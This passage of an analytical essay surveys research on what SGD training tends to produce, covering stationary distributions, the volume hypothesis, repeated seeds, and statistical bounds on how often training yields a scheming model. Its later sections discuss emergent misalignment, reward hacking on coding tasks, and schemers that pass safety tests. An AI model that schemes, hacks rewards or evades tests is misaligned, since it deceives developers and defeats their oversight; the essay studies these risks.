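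Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a general version of this in the limit of small steps. It covers any two groups of weights where multiplying one group by a positive number and dividing the other by it leaves the loss on every example unchanged. Along each such direction, SGD drifts towards the point where the noise in the two groups is balanced. In an experiment with two weights, noiseless training kept the imbalance constant, while SGD reduced it to zero and so favoured one place on the curve. Adding equal noise in both directions made the imbalance spread without limit, so there was no long-run distribution.

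But every point on such a curve gives the same function, so this drift doesn't directly change what the network does. Information about the initial weights that does affect behaviour can persist through training. In the network with output $a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2$, suppose both inputs are always 1 in training and the target is 1 plus a random error. Each step multiplies both $a_1+b_1$ and $a_2+b_2$ by $1-\eta g$, where $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, so their ratio never changes.

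A run that starts with $a_1=2$, $a_2=1$ and $b_1=b_2=0$ keeps this ratio at 2. As the noise removes the imbalances, $a_1$ and $b_1$ become equal, and so do $a_2$ and $b_2$, so the two products are in the ratio 4 to 1. With small steps, the products stay close to 0.8 and 0.2. If the run starts with $a_1=a_2=1$ instead, they stay close to 0.5 each. The response to the new input $(1,0)$ still depends on the start, however long training lasts. Weight decay doesn't remove this dependence, because it shrinks both sums by the same factor.

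Ziyin and colleagues find the same memory in two-layer networks whose output is a sum of such products times a single input. With three or more layers, the nonzero products instead become equal in size. The paper also derives exact stationary distributions for these networks. Suppose a two-layer network has a single product $v$, its inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1, and the target is the input plus an independent error with the same variance. The loss is lowest at $v=1$. If the step size divided by the batch size is 0.01, the most likely positive value of $v$ is about 0.97. If that ratio is above 1/3, all the probability goes to $v=0$ and the network learns nothing.

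Even below 1/3 there are infinitely many stationary distributions. If all the weights start at zero, every gradient is zero and the weights stay there. Any mixture of this all-zero state with the distribution over positive values is therefore also stationary, and the starting distribution determines the proportions. This case matters little in practice because ordinary random weights rarely start exactly at zero. The frozen ratio of two products is a bigger problem, since ordinary starting weights give it many different values.

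### Whether real training gets that far

Developers usually lower the step size during training, so there is no fixed temperature. If we cut the noise in the two-well example to a tenth, the factor for leaving the noisier well rises from 148 to about $5\times10^{21}$. From then on, runs stay in their current well. Azizian and colleagues note that when the step size falls towards zero, the process is no longer ergodic and its final distribution depends on where it started. In 2024 they knew of no result that gave the odds in this case.

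Most training is also short. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that people train deep networks for only a few passes through the data, whereas their test of long-run behaviour used 100,000. Citing work on Langevin dynamics, they hoped that typical step and batch sizes would make convergence fast. Azizian and colleagues point out that the guarantees in that work become vacuous when the noise is as small as in SGD, because the upper bounds on convergence time grow exponentially as the temperature falls.

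The long-run distribution also depends on the optimizer. Wu and colleagues describe SGD with momentum as Langevin motion with mass and friction, in which the step size again acts as a temperature. They conclude that its steady state isn't the Gibbs distribution. Adam, which developers commonly use for language models, changes the dynamics further by dividing each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient.

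A simplified calculation shows how much the choice of optimizer could change the long-run distribution. Suppose two weights have independent noise and the same curvature, but the gradient noise in the first is four times as large. Under SGD, the first weight's long-run variance is 16 times that of the second. If noise dominates the gradients, Adam divides the first weight's steps by a number four times as large as the second's. This reduces both the noise and the pull towards the minimum, and the ratio of variances falls to 4. So we can't simply apply a distribution derived for SGD to a model trained with Adam.

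Language models are also trained in several stages. Developers first train a model to predict text and then change the objective, for example by rewarding helpful answers. Each stage starts from the weights that the previous stage produced. If the last stage ran long enough to reach a unique stationary distribution, a model that had learned to predict text and a model with random weights would end up with the same odds of every behaviour, and the first stage would be wasted effort. Developers run the first stage because the starting weights make a large difference to the result, so the later stages evidently don't run long enough to erase that difference.

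The weights might still reach a local equilibrium. Hu and colleagues describe how SGD with small steps can settle within one well long before it moves to another. The noise could then determine how the weights are spread within a region, while earlier training determines which region they are in. The same division appeared in non-ergodic gases. If schemers and training saints lie in different regions, their relative odds depend on how training reached those regions, so a stationary distribution for the final stage doesn't determine them.

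## Random networks compared with trained ones

Real training runs usually stop while the weights still depend on their starting values, so a stationary distribution can't give the odds of different trained networks. According to a simpler proposal, the volume hypothesis, the probability that training finds a function is roughly proportional to the volume of weight settings that compute it, measured by the distribution used to draw the initial weights. If this is true, we can estimate the odds by drawing weights at random from that distribution and keeping the networks that fit the data. In experiments on small networks, this method sometimes agrees closely with training but sometimes gives much worse networks.

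### From weights to functions

Any distribution over weights induces a distribution over functions. The probability of a function is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it. If $p_0(w)$ is the density of the initial weights and $f_w$ is the function that a network with weights $w$ computes, then

$P(f)=\displaystyle\int_{\{w\,:\,f_w=f\}}p_0(w)\,dw$

This is the chance that an untrained network already computes $f$. To take account of a training set $S$, we discard the functions that don't fit it and rescale the rest:

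$P_B(f\mid S)=\dfrac{P(f)}{P(S)}\quad\text{if }f\text{ fits }S$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit. The subscript stands for Bayes, because Bayes's rule gives this answer to someone who starts from $P$ and learns $S$. Training gives another distribution, $P_{\text{SGD}}(f\mid S)$, which is the chance that SGD ends at $f$ after starting from weights drawn from $p_0$. According to the volume hypothesis, the two are approximately equal.

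The volumes can differ enormously. Suppose every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and a neuron has 100 incoming weights. If all its outgoing weights are zero, the neuron has no effect, so all $3^{100}$ (about $5\times10^{47}$) settings of its incoming weights give the same function. A function that needs every neuron can't be computed with a neuron disconnected like this. Functions that a small network could compute therefore tend to have a large volume in a big one.

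### The learning coefficient

Something similar happens when weights vary continuously. Consider two networks, each with two weights between −1 and 1, so that the possible settings form a square of area 4. The first outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and should output zero when either input is 1 and the other is 0. The second multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and should output zero when the input is 1. Their squared errors are

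$L_1=w_1^2+w_2^2,\qquad L_2=(w_1w_2)^2$

In the first network, both weights have to be close to zero. In the second, only one does, and the other can take any value.

The settings with $L_1$ below $10^{-4}$ form a disc of radius 0.01, whose area is about 0.0003. The settings with $L_2$ below $10^{-4}$ are those with $|w_1w_2|<0.01$. They form a cross along the two axes, with area

$4\times0.01\times(1+\log100)\approx0.22$

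The cross has about 700 times the area of the disc. If we lower the threshold to $10^{-6}$, the disc's area shrinks by a factor of 100 but the cross's only by a factor of 7, so the ratio rises to about 10,000.

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models with many equivalent parameter settings, describes this with an exponent $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within $c$ of the lowest value. As $c$ shrinks, $V(c)$ falls roughly like $c^\lambda$. The disc has area $\pi c$, so $\lambda=1$. The cross has area $4\sqrt c\,(1+\tfrac12\log(1/c))$, so $\lambda=1/2$, with an extra logarithm because the two axes meet. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) note in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that with $N$ weights, $\lambda=N/2$ whenever the loss curves upwards in every direction.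 A lower $\lambda$ means the minimum has more volume at very low loss.

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ depends less on the choice of measure than volume does. Two starting densities that are smooth and positive around the minimum give the same $\lambda$, even if they give different volumes. But storing a weight as the square of another number can change $\lambda$. For a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1 with loss $w^2$, a uniform distribution over $w$ puts 1 percent of settings below a loss of $10^{-4}$. A uniform distribution over $u$, where $w=u^2$, puts 10 percent there, and $\lambda$ falls from 1/2 to 1/4. $\lambda$ also describes only the limit of vanishing loss, so at the loss where a real run stops, a minimum with a higher $\lambda$ may still have more volume than one with a lower $\lambda$.

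### Comparing functions one by one

An early test, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), found that two variants of SGD reached individual functions about as often as uniform sampling of the weights that fit the training data would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made the comparison on a larger scale in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images from the MNIST data set. They identified each function by its labels for 100 test images, so $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different functions could fit the training data.

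The researchers trained the network a million times from fresh random weights, stopping each run after the first pass in which it classified every training image correctly. For the random networks, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide random network. They could not find random networks that fit the training images by guessing weights, because almost no random weights fit all 10,000.

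The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70 percent of SGD's probability and 99.96 percent of the Bayesian probability. A few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of each distribution, and the two probabilities of a common function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the random networks. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for other optimizers, including Adam, and for other kinds of network and data.

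The agreement on 913 functions is impressive but less detailed than it may seem. Mingard and colleagues report that some test images are much harder than others and that errors on different images are roughly independent. The probability of a function is then roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. Two methods will therefore agree on hundreds of functions if each image is about equally hard for both.

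The comparison also used an approximation of random networks. Mingard and colleagues mention that other researchers found larger differences when they used Monte Carlo methods to sample finite-width networks.

Two training methods can have similar accuracy but differ substantially in which functions they find. As a further check, Mingard and colleagues simulated gradient descent in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69 percent, close to SGD's 1.88 percent, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8 percent of SGD's probability.

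### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, used actual random networks. Their "guess and check" procedure draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, tests the network on the training images, and starts again if the network misclassifies any. The networks had more than 10,000 weights and had to sort between 2 and 32 training images into two classes. Larger training sets are impractical, because even 32 images have $2^{32}$, or over four billion, possible labellings.

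They reported that the random networks classified new images about as well as networks trained with SGD. But they compared only networks that had a similar training loss after their weights were rescaled. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most random networks that fit the data have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that how closely SGD matches random networks in accuracy depends on the size of its starting weights. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD starting from weights between −1 and 1 reached an average accuracy of 83.6 percent on new images, and random networks reached 82.8 percent. Those starting weights are unusually large. Once such a network classifies the training images correctly, its outputs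 are so large that the loss and its slope are almost zero, and SGD practically stops. With the smaller starting weights developers normally use, SGD reached 96.3 percent, while the random networks did no better than before.

This result counts against the volume hypothesis in its simple form. In these networks, doubling all the weights in one layer doubles the outputs but doesn't change which class gets the higher score. So drawing each layer's weights uniformly from a narrower range doesn't change the probability of any classifier. But it raised SGD's accuracy by almost 13 percentage points, so volume can't be the only thing that determines which classifier SGD finds.

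Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted the training images. The loss stays positive even when every label is right, so SGD kept lowering it, and accuracy on new images rose in almost every case. The final networks looked much like those from an ordinary start. The distribution of random fitting networks is therefore not invariant under SGD, so it fails the first requirement for justifying a measure by dynamics.

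The comparison also depends on the networks' width and depth. Making the networks wider improved SGD's results but hardly affected the random networks. Making them deeper made the random networks worse, while SGD's accuracy fell or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for these tiny training sets.

### Larger training sets

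In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) managed to use up to 600 training images and ten classes. Each weight in their networks is either −1 or 1, so volume is the number of weight settings. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, too many to try every setting, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how common each pair of training and test accuracy is, and it tends to avoid the common pairs so that it also visits rare ones. From these estimates, they worked out how test accuracy is distributed among the networks that fit every training image.

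The table gives results for their basic network. The random column shows the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data. Both kinds of training used a version of Adam for binary weights. "Gradient descent" used all the images at each step, and "SGD" used small batches.

| Data | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
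| MNIST (digits) | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST (digits) | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Training always did better, but its lead was much smaller with 600 images than with 30. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this difference in data explains the earlier disagreement. Peleg and Hein used very few images and found a large gap. In a 2026 study, Yang and others used large data sets and found that, in many cases, the most common low-loss networks generalized as well as carefully trained ones.

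This explanation seems plausible, but the evidence is mixed. The lead always shrank between 30 and 300 images, but in several cases it grew slightly between 300 and 600. A lead in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods become more accurate. On the digits, a random network made 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by gradient descent when both had 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both had 600, so the relative gap widened.

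A recent theorem helps explain why random networks should improve with more data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width $W$ and depth $D$, with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range and kept only if they fit $n$ training examples almost exactly. Suppose a smaller network, of width $W_0$ and depth $D_0$, can also explain the data. Then with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network is noticeably wrong is at most of order

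$\dfrac{W_0D_0\,WD}{n}$

apart from constants and logarithms. The reason is the one that the idle neuron illustrates. There are very many ways to build the small network into the large one, and together they have far more volume than the fitting networks that do badly on new inputs. With real-valued weights, Madhow and Wang can't simply set the unused connections to zero, since that would give a set of volume zero. They show instead that the small network still works when every weight moves slightly.

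With $W=1{,}000$, $W_0=10$ and both depths equal to 3, the expression is $90{,}000/n$, so the bound gives no information about a network trained on a few hundred images. The bound also applies only to random networks, not to those that SGD finds.

Volume may also explain why networks learn less from small training sets. Weights found by training on a large data set also fit any small part of it, but *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests that training on the small part alone doesn't find those weights because they occupy too little volume.

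### Language models

Nobody could find a language model by drawing random weights until one set worked. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that random initial weights have a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They measured how far they could move from the trained weights in many random directions before the model's predictions changed by more than a set amount, then used these distances to estimate the volume of the region where predictions stay within that limit.

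The estimate could be far too low, because a few unusually long directions can contain most of the volume and random directions tend to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimate by favouring directions in which the loss seems flat, but they don't know how close their answer is to the true volume. The volume hypothesis depends on how the volumes of networks that fit the data compare with each other, so a tiny volume is not evidence against it.

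They compared two image classifiers of 3.4 million weights, one trained normally and the other trained to fit the same images while doing badly on a separate set. The second network ended with a smaller volume around it, as the hypothesis predicts. This shows that a network that generalizes better can also have a larger volume, but it doesn't show that SGD's probability of reaching a network is proportional to its volume.

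Random sampling becomes practical for much larger models if it starts from trained weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added normally distributed random changes, with a standard deviation of 0.005, to the weights of language models that had 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. In larger models, a higher proportion of the changes improved accuracy on tasks such as mathematics problems, though a change that helped with one task often hurt another. Trying 5,000 random changes and taking a vote among the 50 best resulting models on each answer worked about as well as standard reinforcement learning on some models with up to 8 billion weights. Gan and Isola attribute part of the gain to better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

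These results suggest that useful changes are common near the weights of a large trained model, but they don't show that reinforcement learning finds each change in proportion to its volume. They also depend on a measure centred on weights that earlier training produced. In a small model of simple curves, Gan and Isola found that the same kind of sampling was useless without prior training, and that it produced varied solutions only if that training had been varied.

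### Low-loss regions and basins of attraction

Where guess and check ends up depends on the size of each region where the loss is low, while gradient descent depends on the size of each region's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points that lead to it. Suppose a network has one weight, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its loss has a peak at 0.8 with a valley on each side. The loss is below our threshold on a stretch of length 0.01 in the left valley and 0.1 in the right valley. Guess and check ends in the right valley about 91 percent of the time, while gradient descent with small steps ends in the left valley 80 percent of the time.

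The volume hypothesis therefore holds only if the size of each basin of attraction is roughly proportional to the size of the low-loss region inside it. This could be true for many real networks, but it doesn't follow from SGD's update rule.

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version says that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. This would be true if the noise were equal in all directions and training reached the Gibbs distribution. They think it is probably false for real networks, even within a single valley. For the loss $(x^2+4y^2)/2$, a Gibbs distribution is twice as wide in $x$ as in $y$. But if the starting weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in both directions, gradient flow reduces the widths to 0.14 and 0.0003 after two units of time, a ratio of about 400.

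In their weaker version, which applies only between valleys, the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the starting probability of the neighbourhood that contains it. If the neighbourhood means the basin of attraction, this is true by definition for training without noise, whatever the starting distribution. To make a prediction that could turn out false, someone would have to identify the neighbourhood without running the training. Scherlis and Belrose suggest testing the hypothesis by estimating the starting probability of the weights that lead to a given trained behaviour, but did not run this test.

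### What is special about the starting distribution?

The initialization distribution is easier to justify as a description of a real process than the measures people use when they count goals. It is the actual distribution of starting points for training, like the distribution of speeds in a roulette croupier's spins, and programmers know it exactly. It also gives every region a finite probability, whereas Scherlis and Belrose found that ordinary volume was sometimes infinite because some weights had no effect on the outputs for their test inputs.

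But programmers choose this distribution mainly to make training work, and they could choose another. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that, in ReLU networks, reasonable changes to it have little effect on $P(f)$. This is partly because the scale of a layer doesn't affect how such a network classifies inputs. They also found that the probabilities of functions that fit the data can differ by factors of more than $10^{100}$. As in the typicality account of gases, a moderate change of measure can't reverse differences this large. It could still change the ranking of functions whose volumes are similar, or the total probability of a class of functions that are individually rare but extremely numerous.

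We can't work out how to weight the end points from the distribution of starting points alone, because the right weighting also depends on training. The volume hypothesis treats training as a simple selection.

In one simple case, the replacement is provably exact. Suppose the earlier network with the loss $(w_1+w_2-3)^2$ has output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and a single training example in which both inputs are 1. Gradient flow keeps the difference between the two weights constant, so training doesn't change the distribution of that difference. If the starting weights are independent and follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero, their difference is also statistically independent of their sum. Keeping only the random settings whose sum is 3 therefore leaves the distribution of the difference unchanged too. Both procedures give the same distribution over weights, so in this case the dynamics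 justify using $P_B$ for the trained network.

The proof fails if we change the starting distribution. If $w_1$ starts with a standard deviation of 2 and $w_2$ with a standard deviation of 1, the trained networks' average response to the inputs (1, 0) is still 1.5, but the average among random networks that fit the example is 2.4. Someone who tested only starting weights with equal standard deviations would find perfect agreement and might wrongly conclude that gradient flow always samples by volume.

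Very wide networks can train almost as if their outputs were linear in the weights, so a similar calculation might explain some of the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found. It can't explain all of it, because their simulation of infinitely wide networks missed a third of SGD's probability. For ordinary networks, the case for the volume hypothesis rests on experiments rather than on a derivation from the update rule. Those experiments support using random networks to predict which images a classifier will get wrong in settings like those already tested. They give much less reason to trust the same prediction after a change of optimizer or starting scale. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, changing only the starting scale was enough to make SGD and random sampling give different results.

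## The same training run with different random seeds

Repeating the training many times and counting the results is a more direct way to find out what training produces than sampling random networks. It requires neither a formula for the long-run distribution nor an estimate of volumes, but it takes a lot of compute, and each set of runs gives the odds for only one way of training.

### What the frequencies estimate

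A seed is a number that fixes the random choices of a training run. The program expands it into a sequence of random-looking numbers, which it uses to set the initial weights and shuffle the training data. In reinforcement learning, the sequence also affects which actions the model tries. Changing only the seed gives a new draw from the same starting distribution.

Call everything else about the run (the data, the architecture, the optimizer and its settings) the recipe. Let $p$ be the probability that a run of this recipe produces a network with some property. If $k$ out of $n$ runs produce one, then $k/n$ estimates $p$ with a standard error of

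$\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}}$

For 100 runs and a $p$ near 1/2, the standard error is 5 percentage points. We are observing the distribution that training induces over behaviours, not deriving it from the update rule. The observed frequency doesn't explain why the odds are what they are or give the odds for a different training recipe.

Many experiments repeat only fine-tuning, the further training on a smaller data set that follows a model's first stage of training, or pretraining. If every run starts from the same pretrained weights, the frequencies apply only to that pretrained model. If pretraining determines whether a model acquires a certain goal, we learn no more about the odds of that goal from a hundred fine-tuned copies than from one.

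### A hundred copies of BERT

An early experiment of this kind used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small final layer.

On new examples like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues also tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear in both sentences will say it does. On pairs like this, where guessing would give 50 percent, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2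 percent, with an average of 19 percent and a standard deviation of 17 points.

The effect of the seed also depended on the type of sentence. The 100 copies' scores varied widely on another type, but no copy scored above 4 percent when the first sentence was passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", and the second wrongly claimed that the student stopped the doctor.

Some of the spread between runs comes from the test, because two equally good networks can score differently on a limited set of questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated this effect from real differences by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another task. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and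 2.08, so nearly all of its spread came from real differences between runs.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive local minima, so which one a training run reaches is essentially arbitrary. Later work supports part of this explanation. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and others found that the copies that did relatively well on the shortcut test and those that failed it lie in separate basins of the loss. This fits the idea that training settles within a region, but it doesn't show how the odds of reaching each region depend on the starting weights.

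### Agents that go right

An experiment with the video game CoinRun came closer to measuring goals. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). When they moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This behaviour was consistent across seeds.

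An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it by accident, so a test of its goal needs a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59 percent of levels, while a program that moved right at random, with some jumps, collected it in 55.5 percent. The small difference could reflect the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive rather than any desire for the coin.

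Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2 percent of levels greatly increased how often agents went for the coin in the test, and higher percentages increased it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over only the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

These changes to the data penalize agents that always run to the end, but many strange rules still fit every training level and fail elsewhere. Agents learned to get the coin anyway, so the distribution that training induces over the rules that fit is far from uniform. It is also very sensitive to the training setup, because changing one level in fifty largely reversed the result.

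The seed mattered more when an agent had to choose between colour and shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze. They traced the behaviour to how images store colour, as separate amounts of red, green and blue. Agents learned to find the goal using one of these channels, and the choice of channel was arbitrary, so retraining with a different seed could change which object an agent preferred. Some preferences were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze competently. At that rate, an experimenter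 who trained 100 agents would have an 82 percent chance of seeing none with that preference.

The order of training also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one coloured shape and then, in most cases, a second one. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and swapping the stages could change the final preferences substantially. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Brown and Young predicted the preferences fairly accurately with a simple model of how a few hidden variables change during training. They trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so their results show how preferences depend on the sequence but not how much they vary between seeds.

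### Language models trained from scratch

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest public collection of repeated language-model runs. It has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and the seed changes both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. Learning followed much the same course in nearly all of the 50 runs. On the tests where the models did better than chance, only two runs had an accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-weight models whose loss had jumped during training. Two out of ten gives only a rough estimate of how common such runs are, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 56 percent.

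Models with similar accuracy still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on a scale from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect agreement), and it settled at about 0.5. For a question with four equally popular answers, this means two models agree about 62 percent of the time.

Larger models may vary less from seed to seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to the next word or piece of a word. The models' predictions diverged early in training. Those of larger models then slowly became more alike again, but those of smaller models never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, so we can't assume that they would also agree in unusual situations, where a hidden goal would matter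 most.

A wide distribution over weights can also produce a narrow distribution over behaviours. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how models with 14 million weights learn to use context to interpret ambiguous words. Performance developed in much the same way for every seed, but the parts of the network most involved in the task were in different layers for different seeds.

### Seeds that divide the runs in two

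In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used enough seeds to see the shape of the distribution. In one experiment, they trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary. The correct rule turns "The dog that can bark does sleep" into "Does the dog that can bark sleep?", while the simpler rule gives "Can the dog that bark does sleep?" The test used sentences where the rules disagree, so a model scores 100 percent if it always follows the correct rule and zero if it always follows the simpler one.

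The training data also contained ordinary statements, some of which had a structure that encourages the correct rule. When 90 percent of the statements had this structure, most of the 80 runs of a six-layer model scored 100 percent, but some scored zero. Three-layer models clustered around 70 percent and rarely applied either rule consistently. Changing the mix changed the odds of each rule, but the wrong rule still appeared even when all the statements had this structure.

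Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a larger model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. They replaced its last layers with random ones 80 times and trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 percent of the mix, most copies failed to answer in the required format. At 10 percent, the copies divided into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, and above 20 percent they all did at least about as well as guessing. A version with 1.5 billion weights reached that level consistently at 10 percent. The training losses across the 80 seeds formed a single smooth peak, with no sign of separate groups. Developers therefore can't conclude from similar losses in repeated runs that the models have learned the same thing.

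### Misaligned behaviour

Researchers have also repeated some experiments on bad behaviour with different seeds, though usually only a few. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models with two seeds each, comparing copies trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, three with only one seed, and the other seven with neither.

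The yes-or-no classification exaggerates some of these differences. On a ten-point scale, the insecure version of Llama-3.1-70B was worse by 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, but only the second difference was significant. Two seeds are enough to show that the size of the effect varies, but not whether runs fall into separate groups.

The training settings also had a large influence. In five of the seven cases with a significant effect, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the effect by stopping training earlier, when the model had already learned at least 90 percent of the coding task. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3 percent of its original value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

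Other results suggest less sensitivity. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used five seeds per setting and found that fine-tuning always made models substantially more harmful. In the setting with the widest spread, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for minima where a model learns the narrow task equally well but stays better aligned. They found no strong examples.

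The largest of these experiments concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights on coding problems, in 325 runs using 33 recipes. They recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. This step varied between runs of the same recipe and also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. For each of eight recipes with ten runs, they used five runs to predict the median step of the other five. These predictions were off by 24 percent on average.

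A simulator did better, with an average error of 11 percent, although Deng and colleagues had fitted it only to runs of the smaller model. The simulator keeps a set of probabilities for each coding problem (a correct answer, a hack or something else), draws outcomes from them and updates them by learned rules. These rules are a law of motion for behaviours instead of weights, and they yield a distribution that researchers can test with further runs. But the simulator covers only hacks that a detector can recognise, and it needs reference runs on the same set of problems.

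### Are these odds like a coin's?

A split between seeds doesn't show that the odds are fragile. A coin's results split about evenly between heads and tails, and the odds hardly change when a different person tosses it. The method of arbitrary functions explains this stability by how finely heads and tails alternate across the starting conditions. We can't learn whether training has this feature by repeating a run with new seeds, because every seed draws from the same starting distribution. We would have to change that distribution, keep the rest of the training setup fixed and check whether the frequencies stay the same.

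Peleg and Hein changed the starting distribution by reducing the size of the starting weights, and their networks became much more accurate. The studies of language models mostly changed the data, the model's size or the optimizer's settings. They show that the odds depend heavily on the recipe, but not how much the odds depend on the starting distribution within a recipe.

When nearly all seeds agree, the result looks more like a gas spreading through its box, but it is guaranteed to hold only under much smaller changes to the starting distribution. If 1 percent of runs have some property, a new starting distribution that at most doubles the density anywhere can raise this to at most 2 percent. Ordinary changes can raise the density far more than that. For example, drawing 1,000 weights from a range that is 1 percent narrower multiplies the density by $0.99^{-1000}$, or about 23,000. The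 frequency may well stay near 1 percent anyway, but only further runs or a proof about training could establish that.

### If no run produces a schemer

Suppose we train a model $n$ times and find no schemers. If each run has an independent probability $p$ of producing one, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\dfrac{3}{n}$

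The approximation works because $-\log 0.05$ is about 3. The bound is 3 percent with 100 runs and 26 percent with ten. A bound of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 runs. With a single run the exact bound is 95 percent, so one well-behaved model rules out very little.

This calculation assumes that we would recognise a schemer. If our tests catch each schemer with probability $s$, the bound becomes roughly $3/(ns)$. With 100 runs and tests that catch one schemer in ten, the bound rises to about 30 percent. If schemers always pass the tests, we learn nothing about how common they are, however many runs we do.

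The bound also differs from the probability that the next model will be a schemer. Calculating that probability requires a prior distribution over $p$, which brings back the problem of the cube factory. After one clean run, the probability is 1/3 if we start with every value of $p$ equally likely, and 1/5 if we start with every value of $\sqrt p$ equally likely. After 100 clean runs, both figures are below 1 percent, so the choice of prior matters much less in absolute terms when the experiment is large.

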